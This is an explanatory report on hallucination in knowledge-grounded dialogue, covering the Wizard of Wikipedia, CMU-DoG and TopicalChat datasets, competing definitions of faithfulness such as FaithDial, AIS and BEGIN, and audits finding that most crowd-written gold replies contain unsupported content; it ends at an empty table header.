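# Hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue: unfaithfulness to the provided knowledge

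## The task and the three datasets

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is a natural language processing task in which a system converses and must base each reply on a text it is given, such as a sentence from Wikipedia or part of a news article. Researchers took up the task in the late 2010s, hoping to make open-ended chat systems more informative. Their systems often added information that the text did not support, which in this field counts as hallucination even when the information is true. Much of the evidence on how common hallucination is and what causes it concerns three datasets of English conversations between paid crowd workers: Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW), CMU Document Grounded Conversations (CMU-DoG) and TopicalChat.

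### Inputs and output

At each turn, the system receives the conversation history and a knowledge snippet, which is the text provided for that turn, and produces the next utterance. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, write the history as u₁ … uₙ₋₁ and the snippet as a set of pieces k₁ … kⱼ. The reply uₙ must cohere with the history, and at least one of those pieces must support it. A reply therefore fails if it copies the snippet and ignores the other speaker, or if it is lively but invents a fact. The task resembles answering questions about a document, but the other speaker often makes a remark instead of asking a question, so many more kinds of reply are possible.

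*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one speaker works as a lifeguard. The partner reads in the snippet that lifeguard services in some areas also carry out mountain rescues, and paraphrases this in reply. The lifeguard then asks how the partner knows so much. The partner's answer, that they have spent time around beaches and are not a strong swimmer, is natural, but no encyclopedia article could support it.

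A system can also reply without being given a snippet. A language model can rely on the factual information stored in its parameters during training, with only the dialogue history as input. Another design first searches a large collection such as Wikipedia, selects a passage and then replies. In most hallucination studies, the system is given a text that someone has already chosen.

Dinan and colleagues tried all three arrangements on the same data and scored the replies by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reply a human wrote. On topics that also occurred in training, a text-generating model with no snippet scored 17.8. The best model that had to pick its own sentence from search results scored 18.9, and the best model given the sentence the human had picked scored 35.5. Picking the sentence was evidently hard, because their best selector agreed with the human only about a quarter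 of the time. The jump to 35.5 somewhat overstates the improvement, though, because a chat can continue in many sensible ways and the human's sentence reveals which one the human took.

*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) explicitly simplifies the task by giving the model text that has already been selected. This makes errors easier to interpret, because if a model invents a fact when the relevant sentence is in its input, a failed search cannot be the cause.

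Giving a model the text makes its answers much more likely to be supported by that text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions in conversation with and without the relevant document. Annotators then checked 200 answers from each version against that document. Among the answers they could interpret, the document fully supported 87 to 88% when the model had it and 22 to 25% when the model answered from memory. An answer from memory may be correct even if that document doesn't support it, so the gap is in faithfulness, not accuracy.

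### Collecting the conversations

In WoW, one worker played the "apprentice", a curious learner who could say anything and saw no Wikipedia text. The other played the "wizard", a knowledgeable partner who saw the results of an automatic Wikipedia search, about 61 sentences at a time, which changed with every turn. Before writing a reply, the wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to it, and that sentence is the snippet. If nothing fitted, the wizard could choose "no sentence used", which happened 6.2% of the time. The wizard could mark only one sentence even when drawing on two, so some replies that look unsupported may rest on another sentence from the same screen.

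Dinan and colleagues told the wizard to inform the partner without parroting the text, and to present the information in a fun and engaging way where possible. The apprentice also had to keep the conversation engaging while going into depth. They collected 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including commuting and Gouda cheese.

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduced CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 popular films. Zhou and colleagues cut each film's Wikipedia article down to four sections. The first gave basic facts, cast, ratings and critics' remarks, and the other three each described a key scene in one paragraph. Workers saw the first section at the start and a new one after every few exchanges. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document and had to persuade the other to watch the film or to skip it, while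 the other pretended to be interested and gathered information. In the remaining 1,984, both workers had the same document and were told to imagine they had just watched the film, discuss the document and show whether they liked the film.

This was the only one of the three protocols that banned outside knowledge outright. Workers with the document were told, "You cannot use information you personally know that is not included there." The rule fit poorly with the request for likes and dislikes. In one conversation about *Inception*, the worker with the document follows the rule when asked about the running time, saying that the text doesn't give it, but some turns later says they loved the director's *Dark Knight* films.

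Workers did not have to stick to the section on screen, either, so *A Compare Aggregate Transformer for Understanding Document-grounded Dialogue* (2020) uses the whole document, around 800 words, as the model's input. Checking a reply against only the current section may miss support in an earlier one.

Zhou and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to rate conversations, reasoning that a good conversation uses more of the document. They gave 1,443 conversations the lowest of three ratings and 527 the highest. Of the quality measures in the three projects, only this one directly rewards closeness to the text. But they applied it only after the conversations were finished, and they trained their models on all the conversations regardless of rating.

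TopicalChat did away with roles. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023), in *Topical-Chat*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2019, started from 300 entities that people had liked to discuss with earlier chat systems, spread over eight topics such as sports, politics and music. Each worker received a reading set about three of them: opening text from Wikipedia, "fun facts" from Reddit and, in most cases, a *Washington Post* article. The sets came in four configurations:

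- both workers had the same article and Wikipedia text but different fun facts;
- both had the same article and fun facts, but one had shortened and the other summarized Wikipedia text;
- both had the same Wikipedia text and fun facts, with no article;
- both had the same article, Wikipedia text and fun facts.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instructed workers to have a "naturally coherent and engaging" conversation of at least 20 turns grounded in this reading. After each message, the worker recorded where its content came from, and one option was "Personal Knowledge". Partners rated each other's messages from "Poor" to "Excellent", and exceptionally good conversations earned a bonus. The researchers also reviewed conversations by hand and ran automated quality checks.

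The workers' records identify a section of the reading, not a specific sentence. *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (2020) notes the lack of finer links, so researchers have to work out which snippet each reply used. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did so by choosing the sentence whose words best matched the human reply, which works only when the reply is already known.

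The table uses figures from Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) and from *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022). A grounded reply is a human-written reply together with its snippet.

| Dataset | Domain | Source of the text | Grounded replies for training | Average snippet length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 1,365 everyday topics | Wikipedia | 82,722 | 27 words |
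| CMU-DoG | 30 films | Wikipedia | 78,136 | 215 words |
| TopicalChat | 300 entities in 8 topics | Wikipedia, Reddit, *Washington Post* | 134,572 (2021 paper); 292,215 (2022 paper) | 271 words (2021 paper); 300 words (2022 paper) |

The counts depend on how each team prepared the data. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, who kept only wizard replies to an apprentice's message, had 73,571 training examples from WoW, and *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (2023) gives the same number. The larger TopicalChat figure exceeds the 198,306 utterances in the dataset's training conversations, so it presumably includes some replies more than once, each time with a different piece of text. The reported size of the dataset also varies, with 11,319 conversations in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) and 10,784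 in the release notes on Hugging Face's *Topical-Chat* page.

A TopicalChat snippet is about ten times as long as one from WoW, and it is still only part of what most workers had on screen, since the news article alone was 600 to 1,000 words long. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) argue in *FAITHDIAL* that hallucination is more common with longer texts because people find them harder to navigate and take in. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in subject, roles and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length.

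### Engaging as well as informative

The instructions for all three datasets asked workers to do more than report a text faithfully. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues point out that WoW workers could use the documents "at their own discretion" and often added their own thoughts and opinions. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues report that 44% of the wizards' training replies are in the first person. TopicalChat mixed fact and opinion by design. Amazon's 2019 release announcement, *Topical Chat dataset helps researchers address hard challenges in natural conversation*, lists "integration of fact and opinion into dialogue" among the topics the dataset should help researchers study.

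In their 2022 paper on the origin of hallucinations, Dziri and colleagues blame loose incentives, under which workers may ignore the snippet, rely on personal knowledge or invent a persona. This explanation fits WoW and TopicalChat well, but it fits CMU-DoG less well because its instructions explicitly banned outside knowledge. Dziri and colleagues still found unsupported content in more than 60% of the human-written replies in each of the three datasets. The ban was evidently not enough to prevent it, at least when the same instructions asked for opinions.

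People who rate conversations do not seem to care much about closeness to the text either. Dinan and colleagues asked workers to rate how much they had liked a conversation from 1 to 5. On familiar topics, human partners averaged 4.13 and the best text-generating model with access to Wikipedia averaged 2.92. Yet the model's words overlapped far more with the topic's Wikipedia page, scoring 30.0 on the paper's overlap measure against 11.1 for the humans. This shows that a conversation can score well with little of the source in it. It does not show that raters dislike grounded replies, because human partners were better in many other ways.

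A later competition on TopicalChat supports the same conclusion. *A Unified Pre-training Framework for Conversational AI* (2021) reports that the dialogue model PLATO-2 tied for first place both with and without the relevant facts in its input, based on crowd workers' assessments of 100 samples.

### Fine-tuning on gold responses

Most systems in the earlier studies learned the task by fine-tuning, which means further training a general-purpose language model on examples from one of these datasets. *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* (2021) represents each example as a document, the conversation so far and a reply. The crowd worker's reply is called the gold response.

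Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues describe the procedure for T5 and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They join the snippet *e* and the history *x* into one sequence, with markers for who is speaking, and train the model to predict the gold response *y* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, e)

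Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the gold response, given the tokens before it, the history and the snippet, and n is the length of the response. A token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever the worker wrote.

The formula does not measure whether *y* agrees with *e*. The snippet affects the loss only by helping the model predict the reply. Using the snippet lowers the loss when the gold response paraphrases it, but when a worker talks about a holiday instead, the snippet helps little, and the model lowers its loss by making that sort of personal talk more probable. Dinan and colleagues added a second term in one of their models, L = (1 − λ)L_NLL + λL_knowledge, where L_NLL is the same kind of word-prediction loss, L_knowledge penalizes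 the model for selecting a different sentence from the wizard's, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term trains the model's choice of text, but it does not measure whether the reply agrees with that text.

In their 2022 study, Dziri, Milton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each dataset for seven or eight passes, which took only one and a half to three hours. They generated replies with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.6, which draws each token at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 60%. Because the draw is random, the same fine-tuned model can give a supported reply to an input on one run and an unsupported reply on the next.

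## How hallucination is defined and labelled

To count hallucinations, annotators need a rule for deciding whether a snippet supports a reply. Researchers on knowledge-grounded dialogue have written several since 2021. All of these rules count unsupported information as hallucination, even if it is true, but they differ on how to label questions, small talk and admissions of ignorance, which are common in conversation.

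### Faithfulness and factuality

A reply is faithful if it agrees with the provided knowledge snippet and factual if it agrees with the real world. It can be both, neither, or only one of the two.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The text supports it | A passage dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, and the reply gives 1904. | A passage wrongly dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the reply repeats 2001. |
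| The text does not support it | A passage traces the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" to the musical *Carousel* but gives no year, and the reply adds that the musical dates from 1945. | A passage lists Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and the reply credits them with creating and directing *Pokémon*. |

The subway and *Carousel* examples come from Rashkin and colleagues. The *Pokémon* reply came from a model trained on TopicalChat and is in BEGIN, a benchmark that Dziri and colleagues built from about 12,000 model-written replies. The Google example adapts one from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025). In that paper's example, the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful because the provided text gives 2001.

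In everyday usage, few people would call the *Carousel* reply a hallucination. A person wrote it, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest that this person may have seen the year elsewhere. One reason to count it anyway is that an annotator can judge faithfulness with only the reply and the evidence, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains. Another is that users cannot confirm the year from the passage, and a system that adds a correct date from memory in one reply may add a wrong one in another.

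A faithful reply repeats any errors in its source. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators not to consider whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that judgement to a separate task. They say that checking a reply against its source is necessary but not sufficient for good output.

Some researchers are more tolerant of additions. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that information from outside the prompt may still be useful if it is factual. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) says that open-ended dialogue may even need additions to stay engaging, as long as they introduce no false facts. But it groups knowledge-grounded dialogue with summarization and question answering, as tasks where people expect both faithfulness and factuality. Because their aims are mixed, the three datasets don't fit neatly into either category.

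Outside knowledge-grounded dialogue, "hallucination" has taken on other meanings, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus definition. Early work in language generation used the word for content unfaithful to a source, while the strictest recent definitions reserve it for claims that a model makes with unwarranted confidence. Under such a definition, "I think it was 1945, but I may be wrong" would not be a hallucination, although it would still be unfaithful to the passage about *Carousel*.

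### Contradictions and additions

Unfaithful content in a reply is usually called an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts facts in the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds content a reader cannot verify from the source. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations*, a summary makes an intrinsic error by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the document places it in Paris. In another, a summary of an article about Paris makes an extrinsic error by adding that the city has Europe's largest rainforest.

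Both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations can be factually correct. Answering 1998 when the text gives 2001 is an intrinsic hallucination even though 1998 is correct, and adding the correct year of *Carousel* is an extrinsic one. *Theoretical Foundations* describes extrinsic errors as harder to detect because checking them often requires outside knowledge. That is true when annotators are looking for false additions, but if every unsupported addition counts, they only need to check that the text does not contain it.

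The meanings of these terms have shifted in recent work on language models. *The Map of Misbelief* defines an extrinsic hallucination as one with no grounding in the model's training data, so it reflects a gap in what the model learned. This report uses the older meaning, additions to a supplied text, which a rate of "extrinsic hallucination" from a recent paper may not measure.

Neither BEGIN nor the 2022 audit of the three dialogue datasets has a separate label for contradictions, though the BEGIN team tried one in a pilot before dropping it. Evaluations in law and medicine do label contradictions separately. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) sorts answers into fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks clinical claims against quotations from guidelines, and labels a whole claim "contradicted"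 if one point is contradicted, even when the quotation supports the rest. In the dialogue schemes, a reply with one contradicted fact and three supported ones would get the same label as a reply with three supported facts and a harmless personal remark.

### The FaithDial definition

FaithDial is a 2022 dataset for which workers rewrote unsupported replies in WoW conversations. Dziri and colleagues define faithfulness formally, with uₙ again for the reply and Kₙ for the set of pieces in the snippet. The reply is faithful if and only if

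Γₙ ⊨ uₙ for some non-empty Γₙ ⊆ Kₙ

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that uₙ must be true whenever every statement in Γₙ is true. According to one snippet, the internet came into wider use in 1995, when restrictions on commercial traffic ended. A worker replied that more people started using it after some restrictions ended in 1995. The snippet entails this reply, because the reply must be true if the snippet is. If the worker had added that most of those people wanted email, the whole reply would have failed, because uₙ covers everything in the turn.

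Allowing a subset of the snippet to entail the reply makes little mathematical difference. Extra premises never cancel an entailment, so if part of the snippet entails the reply, the whole snippet does too. The word "non-empty" only excludes a reply with no supporting text. The condition does not include the conversation history, so the partner's remarks cannot supply support. It does not require relevance either, so a speaker who answers an unrelated question by reciting the snippet counts as faithful.

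In practice, Dziri and colleagues accept looser inferences than this. In one of their examples of how workers derived replies from snippets, "She finished some of her work" becomes "She did not finish all of her work". Most listeners would draw that conclusion, but it is not an entailment, since someone who finished all of her work also finished some of it. They also accept common-sense inferences, such as that Elvis, an artist, is a person.

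The formula works less well for replies that are not statements. "Hello there!" is neither true nor false. If only statements can be entailed, no snippet entails the greeting, so it is unfaithful. But if a reply is unfaithful only when it could be false while the snippet is true, the greeting is faithful to any snippet, because it can never be false. A simple question such as "Are you a fan of hard rock?" raises the same problem.

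Some questions, however, convey information. "Did you know that the musical dates from 1945?" gives the date as clearly as a statement would. *RAC* (2026), which deals with search systems that ask users to clarify their requests, treats a clarifying question as unfaithful if it contains details that are not in the retrieved passages. Exempting all questions would miss such details.

Under strict entailment, "I don't know" is unfaithful even when it is true, because an encyclopedia sentence about dragons, for example, entails nothing about what the speaker knows. Yet the FaithDial rules explicitly require this reply when the snippet does not contain the answer. Workers wrote the wizard's part as a bot, which in such cases had to say that it didn't know and then continue with something from the snippet.

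A linguist who examined 400 replies from 45 FaithDial conversations found that 48% of the conversations contained something the wizard could not answer from the snippet. Factual questions about the topic prompted half of the wizards' admissions that they could not answer, personal questions 30% and opinions 20%. Annotators in effect exempt these admissions from the hallucination label, because counting them would penalize a system for the most honest reply available.

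### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues base their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), on a reader's judgement instead of logical entailment. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

Before applying the test, the annotator has to know what the reply means. In the paper's main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Out of context, "he" could be anyone, at any time. The annotator therefore tests the reply's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but can be understood without the conversation. Here, that is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall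 Music* came out". "George Harrison was 25 years old" would be incomplete because it omits the time.

The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month *Wonderwall Music* was released, November 1968, but not Harrison's age. The hearer subtracts 1943 from 1968 and gets 25, which is correct because Harrison's birthday came before November. The sentence "According to the paragraph, George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out" is therefore acceptable, so the reply passes.

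AIS thus allows ordinary reasoning, and annotators may disagree about how much. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. These add up to 558 minutes, but a reader can conclude from the source that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if they know that these three films make up the trilogy.

The full definition has four conditions. The system must provide a source with its reply, the reply must be interpretable in context, its explicature must be a complete statement, and that statement must pass the "according to" test. Some statements, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", also depend on the date, so the hearer judges them relative to a given time.

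Annotators judge each reply in two stages. They first see the conversation and the reply, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand all the information in the reply. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because readers who can see it tend to excuse a vague reply and fill in what is missing. If the reply is interpretable, the annotators then see the source and decide whether it fully supports that information. Five people judged each reply, and their majority vote determined the label.

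In the second stage, annotators judge details strictly. A source that dates the subway to 1904 does not support a reply that it opened in "late 1904". In another case, the source referred only to "Veneman" and "she", and three of the five annotators rejected a reply about Ann Veneman because they could not be sure it was the same person. But a reply does not have to be relevant to count as attributable. When asked which era the British Invasion in music happened in, one model listed the bands that led it, and annotators marked the reply attributable because the source named those bands.

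Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that AIS does not cover commands, or questions without presuppositions. For a reply that states a fact and then asks a question, one option they mention is to judge only the statement. They also did not test AIS on chit-chat, where strict attribution may conflict with other things people want from a system. When they evaluated replies from WoW, they chose only turns that followed a message with a question mark, to avoid small talk. They leave open how to judge a system meant to both inform and entertain, which is a serious limitation for the field because most knowledge-grounded dialogue has both aims.

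### Three labels and five

BEGIN uses a similar idea of support but has no interpretability stage, because Rashkin and colleagues had found more than 90% of conversational replies interpretable. Annotators saw the snippet, the previous turn and the reply, and chose one of three labels:

- fully attributable, if the snippet fully supports all the information in the reply;
- not attributable, if the reply contains any information that the snippet cannot verify, including personal stories and opinions;
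- generic, if the reply is "too bland or not specific enough to be sharing any new information".

The third label covers greetings and a bare "I don't know". Dziri and colleagues introduced it because they thought an automatic measure should not treat basic conversational moves and misleading claims as equally undesirable. They also consider it better to admit ignorance than to invent an answer.

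Dziri and colleagues expanded the scheme to five labels for their 2022 audit. They split unsupported replies into full and partial hallucinations, and gave a separate label to replies that are supported but uncooperative, a category based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. The examples in the table are human-written replies from WoW.

| BEGIN label | Label in the 2022 audit | Example |
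|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | Entailment | The partner wonders where dragons came from. The reply is unsure, but describes them as legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures, as the snippet does. |
| Fully attributable | Uncooperative | The partner cannot find a job and asks what the speaker does. The reply explains what marketing is for. |
| Not attributable | Hallucination | The snippet is about time-travel stories. The reply names a favourite, *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. |
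| Not attributable | Partial hallucination | The reply agrees that people portray romance as impossible, then paraphrases the snippet's description of love. |
| Generic | Generic | The reply asks whether the partner is a fan of hard rock. |

Crowd workers in the audit assigned these labels by answering a series of simple questions. They first decided whether the reply contained anything the snippet did not support. If it did, they chose the type of unsupported content, such as an opinion or a personal experience, and checked whether the reply also contained supported content, which separates partial from full hallucination. If the reply contained nothing unsupported, they chose between faithful and generic. They then judged whether each faithful reply was cooperative.

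The order of the questions affects which replies count as unfaithful. In the audit, the "generic" label is available only for replies with no unsupported content. In a later human evaluation for FaithDial, annotators first judged whether a reply was faithful, and chose between hallucination and generic only if it was not. Generic replies are not hallucinations in either case, but the share of "unfaithful" replies would include them in the FaithDial evaluation and exclude them in the audit.

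The audit reports uncooperative replies separately from other supported replies, whereas both would count as fully attributable in BEGIN. Comparing rates of faithful replies therefore requires adding the audit's two categories together. A hallucination rate from the audit may cover only full hallucinations or include partial ones too, which makes a large difference for WoW.

The dragon example shows how annotators treat an admission of ignorance. On its own, "I'm not sure about that" counts as generic. The dragon reply begins with "I'm not sure, but" and then repeats information from the snippet, and the audit labels the whole reply as entailment. The admission effectively takes the label of the rest of the reply. This makes sense in conversation but departs from strict entailment.

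Annotators apply the five labels fairly consistently. In the audit, two linguists reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on 200 WoW replies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Crowd workers reached 0.75. These scores are good evidence that people understand the categories, but they leave open whether a personal remark should count as an error.

### What the speaker is doing

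The audit also has a second set of labels for the kind of speech act in a reply. These come from Verbal Response Modes, a coding system that William Stiles published in 1992:

- disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, as in calling science fiction an amazing genre;
- edification states objective information, such as which items people can recycle;
- advisement guides the partner's behaviour, for example by recommending patience;
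- confirmation compares the speaker's views or experience with the partner's, often by agreeing or disagreeing;
- a question requests information or guidance;
- acknowledgement only shows that the speaker has received the message, as "Mmm" or "OK" does.

A reply can have more than one of these labels, and none of them determines whether the reply is faithful. Edification may be supported by the snippet or invented. Disclosure usually goes beyond the snippet, but the audit labels the dragon reply as both disclosure and entailment. Agreement on speech acts was somewhat lower, with a kappa of 0.78 for the linguists on WoW and 0.61 for the crowd workers.

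The second set of labels shows what kinds of hallucination a system produces, which a hallucination rate alone does not. The kind matters because a system that invents dates can mislead users about the topic, while one that claims to have spent the weekend at the beach mainly misleads them about itself.

### One conversation under every scheme

Dziri and colleagues explain FaithDial with a WoW conversation about surfing, which also shows how the schemes differ. The apprentice would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing as a water sport in which the surfer rides on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. The wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf", adds that riding on the forward face of a moving wave is exhilarating, and asks whether there are many sharks nearby.

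Dziri and colleagues label this reply a partial hallucination and a disclosure. The other results in the table follow from applying each definition.

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Unknown | Only the worker knows whether they really love surfing. |
| Intrinsic or extrinsic | Extrinsic | The reply adds something about the worker and contradicts nothing in the snippet. |
| FaithDial definition | Unfaithful | The snippet could be true even if the worker hated surfing. |
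| AIS | Interpretable but not attributable | Nobody would affirm that, according to Wikipedia, this worker loves surfing. |
| BEGIN | Not attributable | The reply contains a personal opinion. |
| 2022 audit labels | Partial hallucination | The description of riding a wave comes from the snippet. |
| Speech act | Disclosure | The worker reveals a feeling. |

The claim may well be true of the worker, but it would be false coming from a language model trained to reproduce the reply, since a chatbot cannot surf. This is a stronger reason to treat such replies as errors in training data than to blame the worker, who was answering a friendly question.

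According to the snippet for the wizard's next turn, waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. The wizard mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves, and adds that suitable waves are found mainly in the Pacific. Dziri and colleagues label this reply simply a hallucination, with both disclosure and edification. The snippet does not single out the Pacific, so the second claim as a whole lacks support, though one could argue for "partial" because most of that claim matches the snippet. Whether a hallucination is full or partial can therefore depend on how finely an annotator divides the reply.

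In the FaithDial rewrite of the first reply, the wizard explains that it cannot surf because it is a bot, sympathizes about the sharks, and asks whether the apprentice knew what a surfer does, paraphrasing the snippet. Dziri and colleagues present this reply as faithful, but it fails a literal reading of their formula, since a definition of surfing does not entail that the speaker is a bot. A strict annotator using AIS would reject it for the same reason. The FaithDial rules, however, required the wizard to admit to being a bot and encouraged sympathy when the apprentice mentioned something unfortunate. "Faithful" in FaithDial therefore means, roughly, that everything the wizard says about the topic comes from the snippet.

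### Conversation history as support

In the schemes above, the conversation helps annotators interpret a reply, but only the snippet can support it. In 2026, researchers often use a language model to label replies, and not all of their prompts follow this rule. In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge replies to FaithDial conversations. Their prompt accepts a factual claim if it appears in either the snippet or the dialogue history.

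In the notation of the FaithDial definition, the premises now include the history H as well as Kₙ. Adding premises can create new entailments but cannot remove any, so this change alone may reduce the number of hallucinations in the same set of replies but cannot increase it.

The partial hallucination about love would probably change category under the 2026 prompt, which counts the conversation history as support. The partner had complained that people portray romance as unattainable grand gestures, and the reply agreed before paraphrasing the snippet, so both parts would have a basis. Rashkin and colleagues describe a similar case from question answering. A model asked about another album by the Verve repeated a sentence from earlier in the conversation, and all five annotators marked it as not attributable because the source document did not contain it. The 2026 prompt would count the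 earlier turn as support.

Accepting the dialogue history as support is reasonable when a system repeats what the user has just said, because the system has not invented anything. But the history also contains the system's own replies, and the prompt does not distinguish between speakers. If the wizard makes an unsupported claim to love surfing and repeats it a few turns later, the judge could count the first claim as an error but accept the second because it matches the history.

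Other recent judge prompts are stricter about this. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the user's question is "CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE". The judge reads it to find out what a claim refers to, much as an AIS annotator does, but looks for support only in the quotation. *RankJudge* (2026), which covers multi-turn conversations, accepts support only from the reference document. Its judge splits each turn into factual claims, skipping filler and hedges, so it counts claims rather than whole replies. If one claim in five is unsupported, the whole reply is unfaithful under AIS, but only a fifth of the claims are ungrounded under *RankJudge*.

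Ali and colleagues also depart from the human schemes in ways unrelated to the history. They allow filler with no factual content, such as greetings, but count broken or repetitive text as hallucination. An AIS annotator would probably reject broken text as uninterpretable at the first stage, before checking whether it is supported. A hallucination rate from their judge could therefore be higher or lower than one from human annotators for the same replies.

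## Audits of the human-written replies

A model fine-tuned on gold responses learns to reproduce what crowd workers wrote, including anything the snippet does not support. In 2022 Dziri and colleagues applied the five attribution labels to human-written replies from WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, and found unsupported content in 62% to 67% of them. They believed this was the first audit of how much unsupported content gold responses contain. Two other projects labelled WoW replies under different conditions and found higher rates.

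### The expert labels

Two students with a background in linguistics labelled about 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset. The researchers trained them through detailed discussions and had them justify their ratings of 50 replies in writing. Their Fleiss' kappa on the attribution labels was 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for TopicalChat, slightly below the 0.89 for WoW, although the snippets they had to search were eight to eleven times as long. On speech acts, kappa was 0.78 for CMU-DoG and 0.72 for TopicalChat.

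The table combines figures from the audit with the share of generic replies, which Dziri and colleagues added in the FaithDial paper. Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Label | WoW | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| **All hallucinations** | **62.0%** | **66.5%** | **63.9%** |
| Faithful and cooperative | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
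| Faithful but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| **All faithful replies** | **32.7%** | **20.3%** | **23.4%** |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The three datasets have similar totals of hallucinated replies but differ in how many of those replies also contain something from the snippet. About two thirds do in WoW, compared with just over a quarter in TopicalChat and fewer than one in ten in CMU-DoG.

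The audit's text obscures this contrast by comparing two different measures. It describes the hallucination rates of CMU-DoG (61.4%) and TopicalChat (63.9%) as similar, but the CMU-DoG figure covers only full hallucinations, while the TopicalChat figure includes partial ones. The rate of full hallucinations is 61.4% for CMU-DoG and 46.8% for TopicalChat. With partial hallucinations included, the rates are 66.5% and 63.9%.

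Dziri and colleagues conclude that more than 60% of the replies in each dataset are hallucinated. With samples of this size, chance can shift each total by about seven percentage points either way, so the true rate for WoW could plausibly be from 55% to 69%. The expert labels are therefore strong evidence that most replies in each dataset contain unsupported content, but weaker evidence that the share is above 60%.

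People rarely gave uncooperative replies, which recite a snippet without regard to the partner. These made up 0.5% of the audited replies in TopicalChat (a single reply) and 8.5% in WoW. The higher share in WoW may come from its collection protocol, because a wizard who had clicked on a sentence might use it even when it did not fit.

### Larger samples of WoW

To see whether the expert result held at scale, Dziri and colleagues had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label another 4,000 training replies. They used only WoW replies because its short snippets make labelling faster. Workers had to be in the United States or Canada and pass a 14-question test. After a pilot round of about 50 tasks, the researchers emailed workers about their mistakes and dropped those who did poor work. In the main round, they inspected labels every day and rejected bad ones. In the end, four workers labelled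 all 4,000 replies, for 18 to 20 dollars an hour.

These workers found hallucinations in 74.4% of the replies, 12 points more than the linguistics students had found.

Workers on the FaithDial project labelled each wizard reply before deciding whether to rewrite it. Dziri and colleagues report that 71.4% of the replies were hallucinated and 20.9% were faithful. They call this an audit of "the entirety of WoW", but it covers only conversations that the apprentice started, and only 44% of those in the training data. The project's editing statistics imply a total of about 25,000 wizard replies. Workers edited 84.7% of them, but this is not a hallucination rate, because they also rewrote generic and uncooperative replies. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, they also corrected typos and grammar in some faithful replies.

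The lowest estimate of faithfulness comes from the AIS study. Rashkin and colleagues took 200 gold responses from WoW's test set, choosing only replies to messages that contained a question mark. Their annotators worked full time and were trained for the task but had no background in linguistics. They set aside 4% of the replies as too malformed to judge. They found the other 192 interpretable but judged only 30 of them (15.6%) attributable.

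| Labels | WoW replies judged | Annotators | Hallucinated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
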